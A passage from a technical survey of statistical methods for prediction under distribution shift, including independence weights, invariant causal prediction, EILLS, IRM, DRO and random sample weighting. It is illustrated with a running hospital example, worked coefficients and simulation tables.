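| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.1 | 1,000 | 0.393 | 0.600 → 0.507 | 0.405 → 0.392 | 0.376 → 0.359 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.1 | 15,000 | 0.382 | 0.391 → 0.375 | 0.428 → 0.418 | 0.409 → 0.340 |
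| 0.7 and 0.7 | 2.1 | 1,000 | 0.532 | 0.519 → 0.516 | 0.460 → 0.455 | 0.518 → 0.456 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.602 | 0.861 → 0.853 | 0.488 → 0.465 | 0.706 → 0.653 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 2.5 | 2,000 | 0.602 | 0.682 → 0.563 | 0.496 → 0.488 | 0.458 → 0.439 |

Averaging helps in every comparison, with gains ranging from less than 1% to 17%. Even with averaging, DWR does much worse than least squares in the first row. SVI looks less reliable here than in Yu and colleagues' tests. Without averaging, it does worse than least squares in the second and fourth rows. The paper explains that SVI assumes weak correlations among the unstable variables, which could explain its poor result in the fourth row but not the second.

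The gains are larger for nonlinear outcomes. With 25,000 cases and a bias rate of 2.2, averaging lowers SRDO's error from 0.469 to 0.201. The paper also reports improvements on real data, including five prediction tasks from US census surveys in which models trained on data from Alabama or South Carolina were tested on the other 49 states.

The experiments on independence weights overlap in authorship and design. Peng Cui co-authored the papers that introduced DWR, SRDO, SVI and weight averaging, as well as Xu and colleagues' analysis. All of these except the SRDO paper use variants of the same selection rule in their simulations, so a method could do well in several papers because it suits that rule.

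An analyst who has inputs from the next hospital can use another kind of averaging. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) combines several least-squares fits, ranging from unweighted to weighted by the full density ratio, and chooses the mixture from the data. In large samples, the mixture is optimal if the model is misspecified and close to ordinary least squares if the model is correct. The method needs a known target distribution, so it can replace importance weighting but not independence weights.

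### Images and other learned features

In image recognition, the inputs to decorrelate are features that a neural network learns during training. If most training pictures of dogs show them in water, the network may rely on water to recognise dogs. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) adapts independence weights to learned features in a method called StableNet. StableNet passes each feature through several random cosine functions and chooses sample weights that minimise the covariances between the transformed features, so the weights also reduce nonlinear dependence between pairs. It alternates between updating the network and updating the weights. Because each training step uses only a small batch of images, StableNet keeps running averages of earlier features and weights to represent the rest of the data. Zhang and colleagues report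 better results than competing methods on four image benchmarks. StableNet's objective still covers only pairs, so if the features were $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ from the running example, equal weights would satisfy it. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) describes a related method for graph neural networks, called StableGNN.

### Stable variables and causes

The balancing weights that Kuang and colleagues introduced in 2018 came from causal inference. Peng Cui and Susan Athey argued in 2022 that stable learning gives causal inference and machine learning some common ground, because ideas about causes can also make predictions more stable.

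For example, if an input has two values, its coefficient under exact independence weights is half the difference in average outcome between them, with the distribution of all other inputs held the same. For the therapist in the running example, this difference is zero. The difference is also the average effect of choosing Anna over Ben, provided that no unrecorded variable affects both the choice and the outcome, and that the choice doesn't affect any of the other inputs.

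If that last condition fails, a variable can affect the outcome and still have a coefficient of zero. Suppose Anna speeds up her patients' recovery by persuading them to do more exercises, and the number of exercises is also an input. The coefficient for the therapist is then zero, because the number of exercises already accounts for the difference, but sending a patient to Anna would still help.

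The minimal stable variable set can also include consequences of the outcome. For example, patients who recover slowly may take painkillers for longer, so painkiller use helps to predict recovery time and can belong to the set. Xu and colleagues interpret the set as the direct causes of the outcome only when the outcome is a function of $S$ plus noise that is independent of all the inputs. This condition rules out consequences such as painkiller use.

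## Learning from several environments and guarding against the worst case

Analysts use independence weights to look for unstable variables within one environment. With data from two environments, they can often see these variables directly. North is the training hospital from the running example, where the therapist column $V$ agrees with $S_1S_2$ in 90% of cases. South is a hospital where it agrees in 70%. Least squares gives the following coefficients.

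| Data | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| South | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both, pooled | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With 1,000 patients from each hospital and a noise variance of 1, the standard error of the difference between 0.8 and 0.4 is about 0.06, so the analyst can easily detect the change in the weight on $V$. If the second hospital had 89% agreement instead, the coefficients would differ by 0.02, and the analyst would need about 27,000 patients per hospital for that difference to equal two standard errors.

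Pooling the data does not solve the problem, because the pooled model still has an excess error of 2.32 at the hospital with the opposite rule, compared with 2.92 for North's model. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* that pooled least squares finds the right coefficients only if the biases from the environments happen to cancel. An analyst has to use the differences between the environments instead of averaging over them.

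### Testing every set of variables

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from the idea that the direct causes of an outcome predict it in the same way in every environment, as long as nothing interferes with the outcome itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the inputs. A subset passes if the data are compatible with a linear model that has the same coefficients and noise distribution in every environment, and whose noise is independent of the inputs in the subset. The method reports only the variables that belong to every passing subset.

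If the set of true causes $S^*$ satisfies this assumption and each test has level $\alpha$, the reported set $\hat S$ satisfies

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The proof is that the true set passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it does, it contains every variable common to all passing sets.

In practice, Peters and colleagues test only part of the hypothesis. One test compares the regression coefficients and the residual variance between environments. A faster test fits a single regression to all the data and compares the means and variances of its residuals between environments.

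At North and South, every subset that contains $V$ fails. The other four subsets, which are $S_1$ and $S_2$ together, $S_1$ alone, $S_2$ alone and the empty set, pass the practical tests because the two hospitals have the same joint distribution of $S_1$, $S_2$ and $Y$. The set of $S_1$ and $S_2$ passes even though it violates the full hypothesis, since its residual contains $S_1S_2$ and so depends on the inputs. No variable is in all four sets, so the method selects none. The guarantee still holds because it covers only false inclusions, not missed causes.

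### When the right variables fail the test

The method can report $S_1$ and $S_2$ only if their distribution changes between environments. In a misspecified model, such a change also changes their coefficients. Suppose that at a third hospital, West, nine in ten patients are right-handed, patients injure either hand equally often, and the therapist column agrees with the product in 70% of cases. As in the earlier example with mostly right-handed patients, the omitted product then adds 0.8 to the coefficient on $S_2$. A regression on the two true causes gives $S_2$ a coefficient of 1.1 at West, compared with 0.3 at North. The effect of the injury is the same at both hospitals, but a linear invariance test rejects the correct set, along with every other set.

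| Variables in the regression | North | West |
|---|---|---|
| None | mean outcome 0 | mean outcome 0.4 |
| $S_1$ | 0.5, residual variance 2.09 | 0.5, residual variance 2.57 |
| $S_2$ | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| $V$ | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| $S_1$, $S_2$ | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 1.1 |
| $S_1$, $V$ | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.50 |
| $S_2$, $V$ | 0.3, 0.8 | 1.05, 0.16 |
| $S_1$, $S_2$, $V$ | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.5, 1.05, 0.16 |

Peters and colleagues anticipate this outcome. If misspecification makes every set fail, the method returns the empty set, which is safe but uninformative.

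It is worse if a wrong set passes. Suppose the therapist column equals $S_1S_2$ for every patient at both North and West. The model $0.5\,S_1+0.3\,S_2+V$ is then exactly right at both hospitals and all other sets fail, so the method reports the therapist as a cause. At a hospital with 10% agreement, this model has an excess error of 3.60. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, even when the method makes this kind of mistake, the variables it reports are at least indirect causes of the outcome. The therapist is not even an indirect cause, so this example does not meet those assumptions.

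The remedy is to compare the whole distribution of $Y$ for given values of the inputs, without assuming a linear model. Peters and colleagues define this nonlinear version and show that it has the same guarantee. With the original 90% and 70% agreement, three sets of inputs pass at North and West: $S_1$ alone, $S_1$ with $S_2$, and all three inputs. The method then correctly reports $S_1$. Finding $S_2$ as well requires a hospital where right-hand and left-hand injuries are not equally common.

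### Penalising coefficients that change

Fan and colleagues replace the tests with a penalty. Their estimator, environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), minimises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E} E_e\big[(Y-X^\top\beta)^2\big] \;+\; \gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\ne 0}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\Big(E_e\big[X_j\,(Y-X^\top\beta)\big]\Big)^2 .$$

The first term is the pooled error. The second is a penalty that is zero only if every included variable is uncorrelated with the residual in every environment, in which case separate least-squares fits on those variables would all give the same $\beta$. The first term is needed because $\beta = 0$ also makes the penalty zero.

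For North and South, if the model includes $V$, the best weight on $V$ is 0.6. The pooled excess error is then 0.64, and the penalty is $0.04\,\gamma$ because the weight is off by 0.2 at each hospital. Without $V$, the excess error is 1 and the penalty is zero. EILLS therefore drops $V$ once $\gamma$ exceeds $(1 - 0.64)/0.04 = 9$, and keeps 0.5 and 0.3 as the other coefficients.

In the general theorem, the threshold is also a ratio, that of the squared average bias to the variation of the bias between environments. With 90% and 89% agreement, the threshold would be 6,241. Fan and colleagues describe the same effect for pictures of cows and camels, where the background colour is the unstable variable. If the share of animals on their usual background is nearly the same in two datasets, $\gamma$ has to be much larger and the method needs more data.

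The theorem requires that any set containing a variable correlated with the pooled noise has different least-squares coefficients in at least two environments. Two environments can be enough, whatever the number of inputs $p$. Under favourable conditions, the distance of the estimate from the true coefficients is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{n\,|\mathcal E|}}+\frac pn$$

for $n$ cases per environment. When the first term dominates, this is as good as ordinary linear regression would do without any unstable variables.

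Fan and colleagues state their model as $E[Y\mid S]=S\beta_S$, which rules out an omitted term, but note that the main results need only a residual uncorrelated with $S$. This condition holds at North and South, so the misspecification does no harm there, but it fails if one trains on North and West. As $\gamma$ rises past about 2.7, EILLS removes the injured hand from the model, because its coefficient changes the most. It keeps the therapist variable until $\gamma$ reaches about 18, after which only the writing hand remains. Between these values, the model therefore omits the injured hand, which is a true cause, and includes the therapist, which is the unstable variable.

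Fan and colleagues suggest extending the penalty so that the residual must also be uncorrelated with functions of single inputs, such as squares or cosines. This makes the invariance requirement stricter, but a function of one input cannot supply the missing product $S_1S_2$.

### Invariant features and how they fail

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, generalises the approach from subsets of variables to features computed from them. In the formulation given in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), the analyst looks for a feature map $\Phi$ and a predictor $h$ that uses the features, such that the same $h$ has the lowest possible error in every environment:

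$$\min_{\Phi,\,h}\ \sum_{e} R_e(h\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\in\arg\min_{\bar h} R_e(\bar h\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e .$$

Here $R_e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. This problem is hard to solve directly, so the practical version of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to a constant that multiplies every prediction. It is zero if changing this constant would not lower the loss in any environment.

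For a linear model at North and South with coefficients $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_V$, a zero penalty requires

$$0.5\,b_1+0.3\,b_2+m\,b_V = b_1^2+b_2^2+b_V^2$$

for both $m=0.8$ and $m=0.4$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.4\,b_V=0$, so a strong enough penalty removes the therapist.

IRM fails if we add one more unstable column. Suppose the records also name the nurse, coded so that this column agrees with $S_1S_2$ in 70% of cases at North and 90% at South, independently of the therapist once the injury is known. The sum of the two columns then relates to the injury in the same way at both hospitals, so IRM can give each column a weight of 0.45 with zero penalty. The excess error is 0.45 at both hospitals, compared with 1 for the correct coefficients without $V$. Even a model that uses only the therapist and the nurse has a lower excess error in training, 0.79, than the correct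 one. If both associations reverse at a new hospital, the model with all four columns has an excess error of 2.64.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Rosenfeld and colleagues, shows that this can happen more generally. A predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy the constraint and still have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor. More environments help because each one adds a condition. However, Fan and colleagues note that the original analysis of linear models required at least as many environments as inputs, a requirement they call impractical. EILLS and invariant causal prediction would detect the problem with two hospitals, because they examine each coefficient separately. With the nurse in the model, the therapist's coefficient is 0.75 at North and 0.16 at South.

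The penalty is also difficult to optimise. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares two optimisers for IRM on several tasks. On a regression task, ERM had an error of 0.16 in training and 1.37 at test, while an oracle predictor had 0.46 in both. IRM had 0.23 and 0.62 with the first optimiser, and 1.00 in both with the second. On the classification tasks, the second optimiser always ended with a loss of 0.69, which is the log loss from giving each of two classes a probability of 50%, so the model was probably ignoring the inputs. Fan and colleagues say it is unclear whether IRM and its variants improve on ERM, citing Rosenfeld and colleagues and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), by Kamath and colleagues.

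When IRM uses linear features, training on North and West penalises the correct coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, because scaling them up would improve predictions at West. IRM can also use nonlinear features, and a feature map flexible enough to form $S_1S_2$ would avoid this problem.

### The cost of searching

Invariant causal prediction tests $2^p$ subsets of the $p$ inputs, about a billion for 30 inputs. Minimising the EILLS objective exactly also takes exponential time, because the penalty depends on which coefficients are nonzero. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can avoid exponential time in general.

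Gu and colleagues consider a seemingly easier problem, in which the analyst knows all the variances and covariances in two environments exactly and only has to decide whether some subset of the inputs has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in both. They show how to turn any instance of 3SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form, into an instance of their problem. A fast algorithm for their problem would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible. The problem stays hard even if the data identify the invariant set uniquely.

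Finding the best sparse regression is hard in the same sense, but the lasso predicts well without finding it. Gu and colleagues show that invariance has no similar workaround, because unless P = NP, every fast algorithm has some problems on which its estimation error shrinks arbitrarily slowly as the sample grows. This is a worst-case result. Fan and colleagues report simulations with 70 inputs in which an approximate version of EILLS, fitted by gradient descent, worked, but it is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

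Gu and colleagues also propose an estimator that is fast under additional conditions. It adds a weighted lasso penalty to the pooled error:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e} E_e\big[(Y-X^\top\beta)^2\big]+\gamma\sum_j w_j\,|\beta_j| .$$

The weight $w_j$ measures how much predictions vary between environments when variable $j$ is in the model. A second setting limits the computation used to calculate these weights.

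Suppose the penalty weight on $V$ is 0.2, the standard deviation of its coefficients at North and South, and the weights on $S_1$ and $S_2$ are zero. The fitted coefficient on $V$ is then $0.6-0.1\,\gamma$, which reaches zero at $\gamma=6$, while the coefficients on $S_1$ and $S_2$ stay at 0.5 and 0.3. The ordinary lasso removes $S_1$ and $S_2$ before $V$. Values of $\gamma$ below 6 keep $V$ in the model, which suits an analyst who expects most future hospitals to resemble North. But the penalty depends only on how much a coefficient varies, not on why. If the model is misspecified and the data come from North and West, the estimator would penalise the injured hand more than the therapist.

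### Missing variables and consequences of the outcome

Data from several environments can reveal an unstable predictor that independence weights miss. Suppose again that nobody recorded $S_2$. At North, $S_1$ and $V$ are already independent, so independence weights would all equal 1 and leave the coefficient on $V$ at 0.8. The coefficient at South is 0.4, and this difference shows that $V$ is not a stable predictor. EILLS would then predict $0.5\,S_1$, the best linear predictor from the remaining stable variable, because $S_2$ is unrelated to $S_1$ at both hospitals.

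These methods can also remove variables that the outcome affects, which the definition of $V$ excludes. Suppose patients who recover slowly use more painkillers, and doctors prescribe painkillers more freely at one hospital than at another. Fan and colleagues analyse a small example of this kind, in which $X_1$ affects $Y$ and $X_2$ equals $sY$ plus noise, with a different $s$ in each environment. EILLS finds the right model in nearly all cases.

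The exception is when the two values of $s$ multiply to 1. A regression on $X_2$ alone then has the same slope in both environments (0.4 when the values are 2 and 0.5), so the data do not show whether $X_1$ or $X_2$ is the stable variable. A third environment with another value of $s$ would show which one is stable.

A hidden common cause of $S$ and $Y$ is harder to deal with. If an unrecorded illness affects both the severity score and the recovery, the coefficient on severity mixes the two effects, and the mixture changes when the distribution of severity does. Fan and colleagues exclude this case, but Peters and colleagues offer a version of their test that allows it. This version requires only that $Y-X^\top\beta$ has the same distribution in every environment for some $\beta$, not that it is independent of the inputs. The hidden variable must itself have the same distribution in every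 environment, and the environment must not affect the outcome directly. Regression no longer gives the right $\beta$, so one generally has to search a grid of coefficient values, which takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, also allows hidden causes, and it is fast. With environments as the "anchors" and residual $r = Y-\beta_0-X^\top\beta$, it minimises

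$$E\big[(r-E[r\mid e])^2\big]+\gamma\,E\big[(E[r\mid e])^2\big] .$$

At $\gamma=1$ this is pooled least squares. Larger values of $\gamma$ penalise residuals whose mean differs between environments. If all relations are linear and the environments differ only by shifts added to the variables, the solution minimises the worst-case error over shifts that are in the same directions as those in training and up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as large.

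Fan and colleagues criticise anchor regression and similar methods for relying on this structure, which an analyst would need expert knowledge to verify. In the running example, which lacks this structure, all variables average zero at both North and South, so the mean residual is the same at both for every choice of coefficients. The penalty therefore has no effect, and anchor regression keeps the pooled weight of 0.6 on the therapist for any $\gamma \ge 1$.

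### Minimising the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) leaves open which variables are stable. The analyst chooses a set $\mathcal Q$ of distributions that might occur and minimises the largest error over the set:

$$\min_\beta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ E_Q\big[(Y-X^\top\beta)^2\big] .$$

The set usually contains all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong measure this distance with an f-divergence, which depends on how far the density ratio is from 1. Other versions use the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far one would have to move the data points.

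The answer depends on the size of the set. Suppose that at North the set contains all input distributions whose density ratio never exceeds $C$, while the expected outcome given the inputs stays fixed. The share of patients for whom $V$ disagrees with $S_1S_2$ can then rise from 10% to $10C$%, so the best weight on $V$ is $1-C/5$, or zero if $C$ is above 5.

| Largest density ratio $C$ | Weight on $V$ | Excess error at North | Largest excess error in the set | Excess error at 10% agreement |
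|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.80 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

DRO works well here, and it needs only one environment. With $C=2$ it loses very little accuracy at North. But the set includes the hospital with the opposite rule only if $C$ is at least 9, and the training data do not determine how large $C$ should be. The calculation also makes DRO look better than it would in practice, because the worst case in the table depends only on the inputs. An f-divergence set allows reweighting of whole cases, including their outcomes. The worst distribution then gives extra weight to patients who happened to recover unusually slowly or quickly, and the model adapts partly to noise.

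The shape of the set matters as much as its size. At North and South, the error of a linear model depends on $\beta$ only through $-2\,\beta^\top u+\lVert\beta\rVert^2$, where $u$ contains the covariances of the inputs with the outcome. Averaged over both hospitals, $u=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.6)$. If $u$ can move by up to 0.6 in any direction, the worst case adds $1.2\,\lVert\beta\rVert$ to the error. Minimizing this worst-case error multiplies all three coefficients by 0.28, much as ridge regression would. If only the covariance of $V$ can move by up to 0.6, the worst case adds $1.2\,|\beta_V|$, and the coefficients become 0.5, 0.3 and 0. At the hospital with the opposite rule, the excess error is 1.48 for the first set and 1.00 for the second.

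Gu and colleagues make this argument for their own estimator. They object that a sphere around the training distribution does not reflect which directions are likely to change, which makes the solution too conservative. Their weighted penalty corresponds to an ellipsoid that is long in the directions that vary between environments and short in the others. Learning the ellipsoid's shape requires more than one environment.

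EILLS also has a worst-case interpretation. Fan and colleagues prove that the true coefficients minimise the largest error over all distributions that have the same linear relation between $S$ and $Y$ and satisfy limits on the variances. Because $V$ is otherwise unrestricted, the safest weight on it is zero.

Excessive caution can also make predictions useless. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) describes a classifier for a known test distribution that assumes the worst outcomes consistent with certain averages from the training data. Its log-odds are proportional to the ratio $p_{\text{train}}(x)/p_{\text{test}}(x)$. A case that gets a probability of 95% when this ratio is 1 gets only 57% when it is 0.1. With many inputs, most test cases can lie where training cases are rare, and their predictions become almost uniform. The paper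 therefore lets the analyst choose how far to trust each group of features beyond the training data. If the analyst trusts all of them fully, the method becomes importance weighting, whose estimates are noisy.

### Making environments from one dataset

An analyst with a single dataset can try to divide it into environments. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds when the data are split by year of admission or any other variable that is not a consequence of the outcome. Splitting by the outcome would be unsafe because it would make even the true causes look unstable.

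Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM), which Jiashuo Liu and colleagues published in 2021, assumes that the dataset mixes data from several environments but lacks environment labels. It alternates between inferring a partition of the data into environments and learning an invariant predictor from that partition. He, Shen and colleagues warn in *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (2023) that the partition can do harm if the data do not come from several environments. They add that a misspecified outcome model distorts the partition, which then causes errors in later rounds.

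He et al. propose random sample weighting (RSW), which simulates each environment by weighting every training case with a random function of its inputs. As with independence weights, $E[Y\mid S,V]$ stays the same, but the association between $V$ and the omitted term changes. RSW draws new weighting functions at every training step and adds an invariance penalty like IRM's and a penalty on the number of variables.

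Their theorem covers one stable and one unstable variable, both standardised. It assumes that the random weights leave the variances and the correlation $\rho$ of the inputs unchanged, and that $E[V g(S)]$ varies more between weightings than $E[S g(S)]$. The conclusion is that the coefficient on $V$ varies more than the coefficient on $S$. This follows from the normal equations, which give

$$\operatorname{Var}(b_V)-\operatorname{Var}(b_S)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[Vg(S)])-\operatorname{Var}(E[Sg(S)])}{1-\rho^2} .$$

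So the second assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, and whether it holds depends on the weights. In the running example, weights that preserve all means and pairwise correlations can change only the agreement between $V$ and $S_1S_2$. They would make North's data resemble data from a series of hospitals with different rules, and only the therapist's coefficient would change. The method would succeed where DWR fails, and the analyst would not have to think of the product $S_1S_2$.

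If one instead draws a small random weight change independently for each of the eight combinations of inputs, the coefficients on $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ all vary by the same amount, to a first approximation, so the invariance penalty does not favor $S$. In this example, at least, whether the method works depends on the design of the weighting functions, although He and colleagues suggest that practitioners may not need to design them carefully.

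They tested RSW on simulated data with a small random neural network as the omitted term. They trained every method on 1,000 cases from one environment and tested it on ten, using selection rules like those in the DWR simulations. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over the test environments, with its standard deviation in brackets. The noise accounts for 0.09 of each error. "Clusters" means that the analyst groups cases with similar inputs and treats each group as an environment.

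| Method | 10 inputs, training rate 2 | 10 inputs, training rate 3 | 10 inputs, larger omitted term | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.577 (0.442) | 0.712 (0.560) | 0.775 (0.639) | 0.546 (0.391) |
| DWR | 0.517 (0.330) | 0.637 (0.464) | 0.636 (0.445) | 0.591 (0.421) |
| SRDO | 0.594 (0.459) | 0.704 (0.552) | 0.770 (0.631) | 0.547 (0.392) |
| DRO | 0.506 (0.303) | 0.621 (0.269) | 0.650 (0.165) | 0.554 (0.382) |
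| HRM | 0.504 (0.079) | 0.549 (0.117) | 0.551 (0.114) | 0.515 (0.272) |
| Clusters | 0.491 (0.263) | 0.491 (0.199) | 0.525 (0.088) | 0.516 (0.170) |
| RSW | 0.423 (0.075) | 0.467 (0.093) | 0.534 (0.072) | 0.500 (0.172) |

RSW has the lowest average error in three of the four settings, and simple clustering has the lowest in the other. With ten inputs, HRM is about as stable as RSW but less accurate. DRO improves on ERM with ten inputs but not with 20. He and colleagues attribute its uneven results to its being too pessimistic when the set of distributions is large.

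SRDO does no better than ERM here, probably in large part because of the design. Before selection, each unstable variable has a correlation of about 0.9 with a stable one, and for Gaussian inputs the mean square of the exact independence weights is already infinite at a correlation of 0.5. RSW does not have to make the inputs independent, so strong correlations harm it less. As in the DWR simulations, the association reverses in half of the test environments, which favours methods that discard $V$.

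On the King County house prices, again with the oldest houses as training data, He and colleagues found that some methods did worse than ERM. RSW had its clearest advantage in the period that was hardest to predict.

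## Richer models, and what real tabular data show

An analyst can correct the model instead of changing the weights, the penalty or the training data. In the running example, this takes one extra column, the product $S_1S_2$. With unlimited data, least squares then gives coefficients of 0.5 on $S_1$, 0.3 on $S_2$, 1 on the product and 0 on the therapist $V$, so its excess error is zero at every hospital.

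The repair costs little precision. $V$ and the product have a correlation of 0.8 in training, so with 1,000 patients and a noise variance of 1, the standard error on $V$ rises from 0.037 to 0.053. To see what this does to predictions, let $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{test}}$ be the matrices $E[XX^\top]$ in the two environments. The estimated coefficients have covariance matrix $\sigma^2\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}/n$ in large samples, so the expected excess error in the new environment is

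$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{test}}\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\right).$$

With five coefficients, including the intercept, the trace is 5 at the training hospital and 12.1 at the hospital with the opposite rule. For 1,000 patients, the excess errors are therefore 0.005 and 0.012. An analyst who also drops $V$ gets an excess error of 0.004 at both hospitals.

For the repaired model with $V$, density-ratio weights raise the excess error under the opposite rule from 0.012 to 0.033, because the model no longer has any bias for them to remove.

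### Theory for correct models

The trace formula is a special case of the main theorem by Ge and colleagues. For a general parametric model, they replace the two matrices with the training and test Fisher information. The training information measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, and the test information measures how much an error in the parameters increases the loss. Their upper bound for maximum likelihood and their lower bound for all methods contain the same trace divided by $n$. Neither bound requires a limit on the density ratio.

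The theorem requires a correct model, a smooth likelihood with a single best fit, and a large enough sample. For linear regression with $d$ inputs and the normal distributions described earlier, the required sample size is proportional to $d$ for a small shift in the means but to $d^3$ for a large one. With ten inputs and all means shifted by one standard deviation, it is about 420 cases times an unknown constant and a logarithmic factor.

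For logistic regression, the formula gives a sample size in the millions even for modest problems, though Ge and colleagues concede that it may not be tight. Their error bound is more encouraging. In their example, shifting the inputs by a distance $r$ in a direction that doesn't affect the outcome changes the bound from order $d/n$ to order $(d+r^2)/n$. With $d = 10$ inputs and $r = 3$, the bound roughly doubles.

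When the model is misspecified, Ge and colleagues guarantee the accuracy of weighted maximum likelihood only if the density ratio is bounded. They also show that no method beats it in certain worst cases, which they had to construct carefully.

Parametric theory helps only an analyst who knows which terms to include. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study kernel ridge regression, which searches a whole space of functions:

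$$\hat f = \arg\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\,\lVert f\rVert^2 .$$

The norm $\lVert f\rVert$ is larger for rougher functions. Correct specification here means that the true function belongs to the space, which is a much weaker requirement than linearity. If the density ratio never exceeds $C$, the mean squared error in the new environment is of order

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,C\log n}{n}\right)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)},$$

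where a larger $\alpha$ stands for a space of smoother functions. Apart from the logarithm, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. A shift with $C = 9$ thus costs about as much as losing eight ninths of the sample, but the error still vanishes as the sample grows.

The method works without weights if the penalty suits the shift. The best $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $C^{-1/(2\alpha+1)}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 9$, it is about half as large as it would be without a shift. Ordinary cross-validation on training data would therefore give a penalty that is somewhat too strong.

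Minimising the training error under a fixed limit on roughness works less well than kernel ridge regression when the distribution shifts. Without a shift, an analyst who knows how rough the true function is can safely use that as the limit, but Ma and colleagues construct problems with a shift where this fails. If $C$ grows like $n^{2/3}$, the error of the constrained fit does not go to zero, while kernel ridge regression's error falls like $n^{-2/9}$, up to a logarithm. In their simulations, the successful ridge fits were considerably rougher than the true function. Limiting the fit to the true function's roughness stops it from following the data closely enough in regions that are rare in training.

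When the density ratio is unbounded but has a finite mean square, Ma and colleagues add truncated weights and again reach the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory from squared error to other losses, including those for quantile regression and classification.

### Finding the missing terms

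An analyst with three inputs can try every product. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

A quadratic kernel includes the product of every pair of inputs without listing them, but the model still has 5,151 coefficients to estimate, counting those for the intercept, the inputs, their squares and the products. For a model of this type with $D$ coefficients, Ma and colleagues' error bound is of order $\sigma^2 C D\log n/n$. With $C = 9$, the bound falls below the noise variance only when the sample has well over 46,000 cases.

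The sample can be much smaller if only a few products matter. The error bound for ERM by Amortila and colleagues has a term $C\delta^2$ for the model error and a sampling term of order $C\log|\mathcal H|/n$, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of predictors in the class. A richer class reduces the model error and increases the sampling term, but only with the logarithm of the number of predictors. There are about $e^{70}$ ways to choose ten products from 4,950 pairs, and about $e^{105}$ ways to choose ten from 161,700 triples. Moving from pairs to triples therefore raises the sampling term by only half, even though there are 33 times as many candidate products, and the harder problem is searching through them.

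The lasso can do this search quickly, and it succeeds in the running example. When the analyst gives it the three inputs and their three pairwise products, $S_1S_2$ enters first, at a threshold of 1. The part of $S_1S_2$ left in the residual has a covariance with $V$, the therapist, of only 0.8 times the threshold, so $V$ never enters. The other two products, $S_1V$ and $S_2V$, stay out for the same reason. Because the candidates include $S_1S_2$, the model is now correctly specified, so Zhao and Yu's irrepresentable condition applies again, and it holds.

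In real data, however, products usually correlate with the inputs that form them and with one another. Some methods narrow the search by assuming a hierarchy. *A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions* (2013), by Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, allows a product into the model only if both of its inputs have effects of their own, or, in a weaker version, if at least one does. Both versions of the assumption hold in the running example but fail for $Y = S_1S_2+\varepsilon$, where neither input has an effect of its own.

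Whether the assumption holds can depend on the coding. If the records use 0 and 1 for left and right instead of $-1$ and $+1$, the same product becomes

$$S_1S_2 = 4s_1s_2-2s_1-2s_2+1 ,$$

and both hands acquire effects of their own. An assumption that changes with the units in a spreadsheet is hard to justify from subject knowledge alone.

Products with small coefficients are hard to find by any method. With 1,000 patients, the largest covariance between the outcome and any of 4,950 irrelevant products is about 0.2 by chance alone, so a real product with a coefficient of 0.15 does not stand out. Leaving out one such product does little damage, since its proxy would add about 0.07 to the excess error under the opposite rule. Leaving out twenty, unrelated to one another and each with its own proxy, would add 1.3.

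### Why flexible models can still use V

Regression trees find interactions without a list of product terms. A tree splits the cases by one input at a time and predicts the average outcome in each final group, or leaf. At each step it usually picks the split that reduces the training error most. In the running example, the tree splits first on the therapist, then on the writing hand and the injured hand.

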